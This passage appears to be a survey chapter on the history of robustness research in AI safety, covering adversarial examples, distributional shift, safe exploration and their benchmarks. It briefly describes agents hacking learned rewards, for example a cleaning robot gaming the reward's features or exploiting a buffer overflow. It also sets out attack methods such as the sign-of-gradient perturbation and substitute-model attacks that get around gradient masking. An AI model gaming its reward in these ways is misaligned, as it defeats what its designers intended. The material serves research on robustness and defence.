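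It was unclear why networks that did well on new images could fail this way. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the inputs causing these failures might be extremely rare but scattered so densely that there is one near almost every image, just as there is a rational number near every real number. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a different explanation, which does not require a neural network. It argued that such inputs fill broad, continuous regions, and that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches.

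### How small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. If someone changes each input by $\eta_i$, the score changes by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\eta_i$$

Suppose no input may change by more than $\epsilon$. An adversary does the most damage by changing every input by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that every change moves the score in the same direction. The score then moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight.

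With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 1 and changes of 0.01 that all push the score in the same direction, the score moves by 10. If the direction of each change is random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only $0.01\times\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.3.

If this model reports a clear road whenever the score is above zero, and a photograph of a clear road scores 5, an attacker can reverse the answer by changing every input by slightly more than 0.005. If a tester instead makes random changes of 0.01, about twice as large, the chance that one set of them lowers the score by 5 is less than 1 in $10^{54}$. The tester could try a billion versions of the photograph, see no errors and conclude that the model is robust. That conclusion would be true on average across these versions but false in the worst case, even though the model and the set of permitted changes are the same.

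The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. With 100 times as many inputs, the worst-case movement is 100 times larger, but the typical random movement is only 10 times larger. Photographs have many inputs, so a tiny change to each can be enough to change a network's answer. In one demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues did this by changing pixel values by the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

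Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many of them behave almost linearly, because designers build them that way to make training easier. They tested this with an attack that treats the network as if it were linear around each image:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the penalty used in training and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows which way to move each pixel to increase the penalty, and the attack moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. The attack requires no long search, and it would probably fail if networks were very far from linear.

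The attack changed images of handwritten digits by 0.25, which left them readable to people. A linear model that told 3s from 7s went from an error rate of 1.6% to 99%. A neural network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Amodei and colleagues worried about silent failures of this kind in their discussion of distributional shift.

### Why work on distributional shift did not cover attacks

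Adversarial examples resemble ordinary distributional shift in that they are unlike the training data. The correct label for each image also stays the same, as the covariate shift assumption requires. But images altered in this way almost never occur in ordinary training data, so importance weighting has almost no examples to weight. The new distribution also depends on the model. If developers retrain the model, an attacker can search again and find different errors, whereas speakers with an unfamiliar accent do not change how they talk in response to a new speech recognizer.

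Training on more varied data has a similar problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes of 0.25 to every pixel, the same size as the attack's changes. The network still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images. Random changes mostly cancel out, as in the linear example, so the network seldom sees the kind of change it needs to resist.

Adversarial training did much better, reducing the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. At each step, the algorithm generates adversarial examples against the current version of the network and trains on them alongside the ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that developers usually add variations they expect to occur in use, whereas adversarial training adds inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in the model.

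An error rate of 17.9% is still too high for uses where mistakes matter, and when the attack succeeded, the retrained network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. The result applies only to the attack used in training. Over the next few years, researchers tested defences against stronger attacks.

### The agent as the adversary

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites the papers by Szegedy and Goodfellow under reward hacking, not on the security line. The paper notes that a sophisticated reward may depend on an abstract idea, such as whether an office is tidy. Designers can't write a formula for this, so they may have to train a neural network to judge it. That network can have adversarial examples, which Amodei and colleagues call "adversarial counterexamples". Here, they would be situations that score highly although no person would call the office tidy.

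The adversary here is the agent in training. Suppose the learned reward is linear and depends on 1,000 features of the room, again with weights of size 1, and the cleaning robot can shift each feature by 0.01. A robot that acts at random typically changes its reward by about 0.3, and its designer may see nothing wrong. A robot that learns which way to push each feature can gain 10 without tidying anything. The search for reward finds errors in the learned reward, just as the attackers' optimization algorithms did, and this requires neither an outside attacker nor any intent to deceive.

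The analogy is imperfect. An attacker with a copy of a model can set every pixel directly and calculate the effect, while a robot can only produce scenes it can bring about through its actions, and may have to find them by trial and error. But Szegedy and colleagues looked for changes too small for people to notice, while a robot can also make obvious changes, such as rearranging the whole room.

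Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as one remedy, and thought that the choice of network design or a model that represents uncertainty about its own weights might also help. They proposed going further and making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations the system rates highly and a person rates poorly. They noted that for this to work, the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in a somewhat subtle sense, than the one it checks.

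"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested combining several reward functions, but warned that some bad behaviour might fool all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found a similar problem with classifiers. When they attacked a combination of twelve networks, it misclassified 91.1% of the images. When they aimed the attack at only one of the twelve, the combination still misclassified 87.9%. The networks differed only in their random starting points and other chance details of training, so training more copies of the same network seems to offer little protection. Reward functions based on different sensors or different measures of success might share fewer errors.

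Resistance to counterexamples is one of ten remedies for reward hacking in the 2016 agenda, and Amodei and colleagues stressed that it deals with only part of the problem. A robot can hack its reward without an adversarial example, for instance by closing its eyes so as not to see a mess. Still, they had connected adversaries to the design of objectives, as Hendrycks and colleagues would again in 2021. Other ideas in the same discussion also come from computer security. It opens with an agent that exploits a buffer overflow, a common software flaw, in its reward function, and Amodei and colleagues recommended isolating the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox.

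### Security in the 2015 research priorities

A slightly earlier agenda had given security a more prominent place. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out research to accompany an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. They divided "robustness research" into four areas:

| Area | Aim |
|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a system meets its formal requirements |
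| Validity | Make sure that a system which meets them does not behave badly anyway |
| Security | Prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties |
| Control | Let people correct a system after it starts operating |

The area they call validity includes failures that the 2016 agenda would list as separate problems. In one, the designer's assumptions about the environment turn out to be false, which is close to distributional shift. In another, the requirement itself is wrong. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again. Robustness was therefore a broad term in 2015 that covered accidents and attacks, and the 2016 agenda used it more narrowly. When Hendrycks and colleagues put attackers under robustness in 2021, they were partly returning to an older usage.

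Russell and colleagues, however, mostly had different security problems in mind. In the short term, they wanted to remove exploitable software bugs such as Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, and to use machine learning to detect intrusions and analyse malicious programs. They did not discuss adversarial examples, although both of the main papers on them had already appeared. The 2016 agenda at least raised this problem of tiny changes to an image when it discussed learned rewards.

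Their long-term discussion is closer to the 2016 one. They considered building "containers" for AI systems that might behave badly elsewhere, and discussed defending against attacks from "within" a system as well as from outsiders. A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, lists tripwires under long-term security, while Amodei and colleagues put them under reward hacking. In the version Amodei and colleagues describe, designers deliberately leave a vulnerability that a well-behaved agent would not exploit, and stop the agent if it does.

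Amodei and colleagues cited the 2015 priorities and noted that these covered several other topics and discussed accidents more briefly. So they knew of a broader agenda and chose a narrower one, but did not say why they left security out. Olah did not mention security in Google's announcement either, and Amodei and colleagues do not seem to have explained the omission elsewhere.

According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, argued that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa. One reason was that a system in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that hold up against adversaries. The other was that if a serious failure could arise naturally in a very advanced system, an adversary would probably engineer it first. This is an argument for studying attacks even if accidents are the main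 concern, but Christiano was looking for present-day analogies to long-term problems, not explaining the scope of the 2016 paper.

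## 2017 to 2021: Robustness becomes a category, and experiments change its problems

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), published eight months after the 2016 agenda, called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety", which is nearly the agenda's own title. Two of the six researchers who wrote it, Goodfellow and Papernot, had done work on attacks that the agenda cited. The article noted that people who think about AI safety usually ask whether agents far more intelligent than humans will behave as their designers intended. Adversarial examples showed that simple algorithms already behave in ways nobody intended. On this reasoning, an attack is a safety problem because it exposes a flaw, whatever the attacker wants.

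By then researchers had shown that adversarial pictures could still fool a classifier after being printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone. In one case, the classifier labeled a washer as a safe. OpenAI's *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* (2017), from the same month, extended the attacks to reinforcement learning. Small changes to what a trained agent saw made it perform much worse. One agent playing the video game Pong moved its paddle down when it should have moved it up.

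### Adversaries join shift and exploration

Later in 2017, researchers at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, put attacks and accidents in the same category. Their paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), introduced small test environments for eight safety problems. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent loses a point at every step and, in several environments, earns 50 for reaching a goal.

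Each environment has two scores. The agent learns from its reward, $R$. Only the researchers see the performance score, $R^*$, which measures what they want. If $R$ and $R^*$ differ, Leike and colleagues call the problem one of specification. If they are the same and something else makes the task hard, they call it one of robustness. Side effects and reward hacking therefore became specification problems. The robustness category included distributional shift and safe exploration, the two 2016 problems about trouble in learning, and added adversaries and self-modification. The paper left out scalable oversight only because it was hard to express as a gridworld.

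The environment for distributional shift has a lake of lava with a bridge across it. The agent trains with the bridge in one place, and the test moves the bridge up or down by one cell. Leike and colleagues deliberately did not vary the bridge's position during training, because the test would then have been much like the training. After a million training steps, agents using two recent learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points on the test. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

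In the safe exploration problem, a robot that breaks if it gets wet has to cross an island. At every step it receives its distance to the nearest water, so it has the information it needs to stay dry from the start. Both agents learned the route, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm used the distance, because neither had a way to treat it as a constraint.

The adversary in these environments moves the reward rather than altering images. The agent chooses between two boxes, and in one room a "foe" predicts its choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the other box. An agent that always picks the same box gets nothing, while one that picks at random finds the reward about half the time. A2C learned to randomize and did almost as well as possible. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall and wait for its exploration method to move it sideways at random.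 This worked while random moves were common, but by the end of training they made up only 1% of its steps. A random sideways move then came about once in 200 steps, so episodes, which last at most 100 steps, often ended before one occurred.

In the self-modification environment, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, but 90% of its moves are then random and it has trouble reaching the gold. Standard Rainbow drank the whisky because it learns which policy would be best if the agent could follow it exactly, which the agent can't do after drinking. A variant that learns from the actions it actually takes walked around the flask.

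Leike and colleagues suggested giving specification problems higher priority than robustness problems. They reasoned that an agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because a more robust agent will usually collect more reward, but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. Their results give some reason to doubt this conclusion. The agents that ran into the lava lost reward, but their training was over, so they could not learn from the loss. The incentive did work on the island, but a real robot would have been ruined the first time it touched the water.

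In September 2018, DeepMind added a third category, assurance. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced a post in which Pedro Ortega, who had worked on the gridworlds, and Vishal Maini divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), a survey of the field's publications, summarizes the scheme. Specification defines the purpose of a system, robustness means designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling it while it operates.

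Amodei and colleagues had included detection in the problem of distributional shift. Assurance made monitoring its own category, so researchers could treat performing well and noticing failure as separate problems, as the 2021 agenda later did.

The new boundaries were not very firm. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had treated safe interruptibility, which means that an agent neither resists nor seeks being switched off, as a specification problem, but Juric and colleagues filed it under assurance. Putting problems in the same category also did not mean that researchers expected them to have the same solution. Juric and colleagues put safe exploration and distributional shift under robustness and discussed future research on the two together, but they gave adversarial robustness its own heading. For exploration and shift, they saw value in new concepts, in testing and extending existing solutions,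 and in systems that override an agent's dangerous actions. For adversarial examples, they reported that no defence worked against all attacks and that researchers still did not know why such examples exist or why they transfer between models.

### Classifying damaged photographs

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich found that many people in computer vision research had come to use "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness. Speech researchers, by contrast, worked mostly on street noise, wind and background chatter, because these are always present. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a test of robustness to similarly ordinary problems in images. Hendrycks later led the 2021 agenda.

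They took the standard test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, and damaged them in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog, digital noise and heavy compression. Each kind of damage came in five strengths. The result, ImageNet-C, measures the average accuracy of a classifier $f$ over a set $C$ of corruptions $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

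Corruption robustness is an average-case standard because the corruptions are not chosen to fool a particular classifier, whereas adversarial robustness is a worst-case standard. Researchers were not supposed to train on the corruptions used in the test. Earlier experiments had found that training a network on one kind of blur does not prepare it even for other kinds of blur.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. AlexNet therefore scores 100%, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, but it also makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on clean photographs, so they calculated a second score from how much each network's error rises when the photographs are corrupted.

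Suppose fog raises an older network's error rate from 44% to 80%, and a newer network's from 24% to 61%. The newer network makes 76% as many errors in fog as the older one. But fog adds 37 percentage points to its error rate and 36 to the older network's, so it is slightly worse by the second measure. In the real results, newer classifiers were likewise more accurate, but corruption raised their error rates about as much as it raised those of older ones. ResNet-50's relative score was 105%, meaning that corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's.

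Some changes helped. ResNeXt-50 is only one percentage point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs, but it had a relative score of 88.6%, and a larger version reached 80.1%. Training on both ordinary and artistically restyled pictures, to make the network rely less on texture, cut ResNet-50's corruption score from 76.7% to 69.3%.

ImageNet-C still covered only some of the image changes that can cause errors. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) pointed out that it has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects. A network could raise its score substantially by learning to handle noisy pixels.

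### Confidence when the data change

Amodei and colleagues had proposed testing whether a speech recognizer stays well calibrated on unfamiliar speech. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) cited the agenda and reported a large experiment of this kind on images, text and online advertisements. The tests included 80 versions of image damage from Hendrycks and Dietterich, as well as inputs outside the categories the models were trained to recognize.

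One of their measures, expected calibration error, groups a model's $N$ predictions by how confident the model was. In each group $B_s$, it compares average confidence with the share of predictions that were right:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\operatorname{acc}(B_s)-\operatorname{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and 400 with 60% confidence and gets 40% right. The gaps are 5 and 20 percentage points, and their weighted average is 11. A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. If a quarter of advertisements get a click, a model that predicts a 25% chance for every advertisement is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. Ovadia and colleagues therefore used other scores as well.

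Developers often calibrate a network by temperature scaling, which means dividing its raw scores by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data. This worked well on data like the training data and under mild damage, but the calibration error rose considerably as the damage got worse. The constant stays the same when accuracy falls, so confidence drops only if the raw scores become less decisive. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities under shift than leaving the network alone.

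Ensembles usually did best. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten copies of a network from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, which lowered confidence when the copies disagreed. Five copies gave most of the benefit. The advantage did not come from size alone, since a single network with twice as many filters (the units that detect visual patterns) did no better than the original on moderately or severely damaged images.

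Goodfellow and colleagues had found that ensembles did little against attackers. The networks in an ensemble may disagree about a foggy photograph, but an attacker can look for a change that misleads all of them in the same way. This is some evidence that accidental shift and deliberate attack need different remedies, even if both belong under robustness.

Every method's accuracy and confidence estimates got worse as the shift increased. Ovadia and colleagues also found that small experiments could be misleading. On handwritten digits, a method that represents uncertainty about the network's own weights had the worst accuracy on ordinary test images but performed best under heavy shift, and it was hard to get working on larger datasets. When networks trained on digits were given pictures from a different dataset, most methods still gave high-confidence answers. The silent failures that worried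 Amodei and colleagues were still common three years later.

### Shifts that arise in real use

A network that copes with artificial fog may still fail on data from a new hospital. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets, collected with specialists in different fields, with shifts that come up in practice. Some test a model on hospitals, cameras or software projects that were absent from its training data. Others test it on groups that were present in training and measure its performance on the group where it does worst.

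Even measuring the effect of such a shift is difficult. In one dataset, models must find the heads of wheat plants in photographs. A model trained on European fields may do worse on North American ones because of the shift, or because the plants there grow closer together and are harder for any model to find. To separate these causes, Koh and colleagues also trained a model on photographs from both regions. It scored 63.3% on the North American fields, compared with 49.6% for the model trained only on European ones, so most of the difficulty came from the shift rather than from the photographs themselves.

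They then tried three algorithms designed for distributional shift. CORAL encourages a network to represent data from different sources in similar ways. IRM looks for features that support the same best predictor everywhere. Group DRO minimizes the error on whichever group $d$ is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\max_d\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

This standard takes the worst case over groups of examples rather than single inputs, so one unusual photograph does not determine the result.

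| Task | Change in the test | Score without the change | Ordinary training | Best of the three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Identifying animals | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Spotting toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
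| Completing computer code | New software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

The scores are accuracies, except for animals, where they combine precision and recall across species. For toxic comments, the score without the change is the average over all comments. The special algorithms helped a great deal on toxic comments, where every group had appeared in training and Group DRO could directly target the group with the worst performance. On most of the other datasets, ordinary training did as well or better. IRM did especially badly on images of cells from new experiments, with 8.2% accuracy compared with 29.9% for ordinary training.

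These results don't show how often distributional shift lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which it did. They left out others they had found, including one of driving scenes from different places, on which a real shift barely affected performance. WILDS did show that the algorithms researchers had designed for shift were not a general solution to it.

Researchers also disagreed about how far to trust artificial tests. Koh and colleagues cited findings that networks robust to damaged images could still fail on new datasets, and that a method which helped on a standard image dataset consistently worsened results on satellite pictures. Hendrycks and another group of colleagues were more optimistic in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They collected photographs and artworks with real changes in style, blurriness, place and camera, and found that larger networks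 and artificially varied training data helped with some of these changes. Training with added blur, for instance, improved results on naturally blurred photographs. The same methods did little for changes of place, and no method they tested helped with every shift. Both groups concluded that researchers have to test several kinds of shift, since success on one is weak evidence of success on another.

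A different approach gave much larger gains. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the written names of categories, without training on labelled examples from ImageNet. It was about 76% accurate on ImageNet, the same as a conventional network trained on that dataset. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object, CLIP was 89% accurate and the conventional network 38%. On sketches, the figures were 60% and 25%.

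It is hard to say how much of this is robustness to shift. CLIP's training data probably included many drawings, so sketches may have been familiar to it. The broad data may have made the shift smaller instead of teaching the model to handle a large one. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 9 percentage points, but its average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly. So some of the advantage seems to come from not specializing in one dataset.

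Amodei and colleagues had already suggested training on many distributions, and CLIP did this on a scale few people had in mind in 2016. Large pretrained models have since replaced most of the networks in these experiments, and their training data are so broad that researchers often can't tell whether a test input is out of distribution.

### Defences that did not last

Research on attacks went differently, because an attacker can respond to a defence. OpenAI explained the problem in its 2017 post with a thought experiment. Many attacks work by checking how a tiny change to a picture affects the model's probabilities. If the model outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", the attacker can find a change that slightly raises the cat probability, then repeat the process. Suppose the developer makes the model output only "airplane". Tiny changes no longer affect the output, so the attacker can't tell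 which ones help.

But the model still mistakes all the same pictures for cats. An attacker can train a substitute model on the defended model's answers and use it to find these pictures. Researchers call this kind of defence gradient masking, because it hides the gradient that the attacker would follow. According to the post, the two best defences of the time, adversarial training and defensive distillation, both masked gradients by accident. Defensive distillation trains a network on the probabilities of an earlier one, which makes the new network smoother around its training data.

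*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradient. Attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. A strong form of adversarial training was among the defences that survived.

After this, researchers who proposed a defence knew to test it with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with that defence in mind. Many tried to, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen of the recently published defences they examined. The original tests had often used attacks that were poorly suited to the defence or needlessly complicated.

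The result casts doubt on the evidence for such defences, but it does not show that every defence fails, because the thirteen were not a random sample. The fog in an ImageNet-C photograph is the same for every network tested, so a good score remains meaningful, but a good score against a fixed set of attacks may mean only that nobody has yet designed an attack that beats the defence. Carlini took part in both re-tests and then co-wrote the 2021 agenda.

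Other researchers had already broken adversarial logit pairing, a defence for large image classifiers, when Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it helped with harmless variations in images. They made sequences of pictures that differ slightly from one frame to the next, for example because the object moves by a pixel, and counted how often a network changed its answer. When the picture only grew or shrank a little, a ResNet-18 changed its answer for 15.6% of neighbouring frame pairs. On a smaller set of images, adversarial logit pairing cut such changes by 41%.

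*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* compared the two kinds of robustness over a wider range of ordinary changes and concluded that they are independent. The earlier result might suggest that they go together, but the two findings are compatible, since a method can help with several small changes to an image and still give no protection against an attacker. A researcher therefore can't use a score on one kind as evidence about the other.

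### Attackers with more freedom

Most of these defences addressed a narrow threat, in which the attacker can change each pixel only slightly. This restriction made experiments easy to compare, but it is unrealistic. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues reviewed the situations used to justify research on defences and found few in which an attacker would have to keep changes too small to see.

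Road signs were a favourite example. OpenAI's 2017 post had described attackers who use stickers or paint to make a car mistake a stop sign for another sign. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could make a car miss a stop sign by knocking it over. Cars have to cope with fallen signs anyway, because wind also knocks signs over. Similarly, an attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can try many pictures until one gets through, without making an invisible change to any of them.

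They wanted researchers to state what the attacker is trying to achieve, what the attacker knows, and which inputs the attacker can really produce, but they did not conclude that adversarial examples were unimportant. Under the worst-case standard, this meant justifying the set $S$. A defence may work very well against tiny changes and still be irrelevant to a real attack. One reply is that tiny changes are still worth studying, because a network that can't handle them is unlikely to handle larger ones. This supports using them as a minimal test, but gives weaker support for claiming that a system which passes is secure.

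*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) studied an attacker that can't directly alter the victim's input. The victims were simulated humanoid robots trained to play two-player games, such as getting past an opponent to reach a finish line. The attacker controlled the opponent, so it could affect what the victim saw only by moving the opponent's body. The researchers kept the victim fixed and trained the opponent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, without access to the victim's internals.

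The resulting opponents often won without recognizably playing the game. In one game, the opponent collapsed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which could easily have gone past, fell over too. Training the opponents took less than 3% as many steps as training their victims. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it, which suggests that the opponent's odd movements had disrupted its behavior. A limit on pixel changes would not describe this attack, because the opponent only took up positions that were physically possible.

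It is also partly a failure under distributional shift, because the victims had trained against competent opponents and had never seen one behave like this. But an accident would be unlikely to produce exactly those movements. Much of this research has since moved to attacks on large language models, where an attacker can usually write any text.

### Safe exploration as a limit on cost

The 2016 agenda described six approaches to safe exploration without choosing among them. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed that the field state the problem in one standard way. Amodei was the lead author of the 2016 agenda, so the paper was partly his own answer to its call for shared test environments.

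Their proposal was constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a cost $c_t$ for unsafe behaviour separately from its reward $r_t$. It has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym* explains constrained reinforcement learning with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose reckless driving earns an extra $10 per trip and causes one collision in every 20 trips, while careful driving causes none. With any fine below $200, the car earns more by driving recklessly. The designer would have to know this threshold before choosing the fine, and if the fine is far too high, the car may learn not to drive. With constrained learning, the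 designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the car meets that rate.

The simplest algorithms of this kind, called Lagrangian methods, treat the fine as a number $\lambda$ that changes during training. Write $J_r$ for expected reward and $J_c$ for expected cost. The agent tries to increase

$$J_r-\lambda\,(J_c-d)$$

while $\lambda$ goes up whenever the cost is above the limit and down, though never below zero, when the cost is under it.

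Ray and colleagues argued against some of the approaches in the 2016 agenda. Risk-sensitive criteria work on a single reward, so they mix up how well the agent does its task with how safely it behaves. Requiring the agent to stay in states it can always return from rules out good irreversible actions as well as harmful ones. Ray and colleagues also considered the objection to their own proposal that a designer who can't write a correct reward may not be able to write a correct cost either. They replied that an agent could learn costs from people, as it can learn rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting anyone would carry over from one task to another. That may be right, but their experiments did not test it, because they wrote every cost by hand.

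The Safety Gym environments have three simulated robots: a point that moves on a plane, a small car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has three tasks, which are to reach a place, press the right button, or push a box to a target. The hazards include areas to avoid, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. With two levels of difficulty, this makes 18 environments with constraints. Another nine without hazards let researchers check whether an agent can do the task at all. The layout changes at random in every episode, which addressed a complaint in the 2016 agenda that agents could do well in existing tests by memorizing the particular hazards.

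The vases illustrate Lehman's point that the designer's choices decide whether a broken vase is a side effect or an exploration accident. The easier version of the task of reaching a location includes a vase but doesn't penalize the agent for hitting it, while the harder version does.

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Two were PPO and TRPO, standard methods that ignore unsafe steps, and two were Lagrangian versions of these. The fifth, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), is designed to calculate the right penalty afresh at every update. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with PPO's results set to 1.

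| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit, at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian versions came close to the limit but lost at least two thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but broke the limit in nearly every environment. This was surprising because Achiam had led the development of CPO, and it had outperformed Lagrangian methods in earlier tests. The new environments were apparently harder than the ones he and his colleagues had tested it in before.

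Doggo was the hardest robot to train. With PPO, it learned to walk and do its tasks when it could ignore the hazards. The agents trained with the safety constraint more or less met it, but they didn't learn to do anything useful. PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward on average, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of what PPO earned.

Safety Gym's goal was also easier in some respects than the one in the 2016 agenda. Its limit applies to average cost, so it permits some harm by design. An agent that controls the point robot trains for 10 million steps, and would take 250,000 unsafe steps even if it stayed exactly at the limit throughout. That is reasonable when the harm is brushing against a simulated box, but not for the helicopter in the 2016 agenda, which can crash only once. Ray and colleagues recognized that standard algorithms of this type must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about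 them, and thought that agents with a memory or a model of their surroundings might do better.

OpenAI also left distributional shift as an open problem. The random layouts require an agent to generalize, but the training and test layouts come from the same distribution. To study shift, OpenAI suggested moving a trained agent to an environment with the same task but different safety requirements.

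Safety Gym replaced the gridworlds as a test of safe exploration. Later benchmarks have built on it, including *GUARD* (2023), which was designed to compare more algorithms under the same conditions. Newer algorithms have surpassed the five in the table, and the 2026 method by Wendl and colleagues is designed to keep the agent within its limit throughout learning.

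## 2021: Rare events and adversaries become the two robustness problems

Most of the benchmarks from 2017 to 2021 tested changes that someone could name in advance, such as fog, a new hospital or a small alteration to each pixel. In the robustness chapter of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", Hendrycks and colleagues also call for robustness to cases that developers have not prepared for, which are their main concern with both rare events and adversaries.

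### Rare events with large effects

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of an extreme event. Automated trading systems overreacted to unusual prices, and their trades moved prices further. The systems were helping to cause the event they were reacting to, and a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes.

A simplified market shows how this can happen. Suppose that after every fall in price, trading programs sell enough to cause another fall 90% as large. A drop of 1% then leads to further drops of 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, for a total fall of about 10%. If the programs react half as strongly, the total is about 1.8%. A developer who tests one program on recorded prices will not see this feedback, because recorded prices do not respond to what the program sells.

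Their other main example is the stop sign, a familiar object that can look unfamiliar when it is tilted, partly hidden or shown on an LED display. A car should also ignore some stop signs, such as one on a shirt, on the side of a bus or on an open gate. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a short summary of the agenda, adds other odd road scenes, including a pedestrian's reflection and an ambulance in front of a green light. Each of these is rare, but a car that drives for long enough will encounter some of them.

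Some people may foresee a long-tail event. The agenda's appendix points out that a few people foresaw the stock market crash of 1987, though most did not. Developers can write a test for an event that someone has thought of, such as a stop sign appearing on a shirt. They can't do this for a Black Swan, so they can only check whether the system copes with surprises they have invented themselves.

### Why average accuracy misses rare events

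Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the images a car processes shows a stop sign on a shirt, and that its classifier always gets this case wrong. The developers test the classifier on 10,000 images chosen at random. The chance that the case appears at least once is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx 9.5\%$$

More than nine times out of ten, the test set won't include the case at all. Even if the case appears once, getting it wrong lowers the measured accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The developers would need about 300,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing the case at least once. But a fleet of cars that processes 10 million images a day would get it wrong about 100 times daily.

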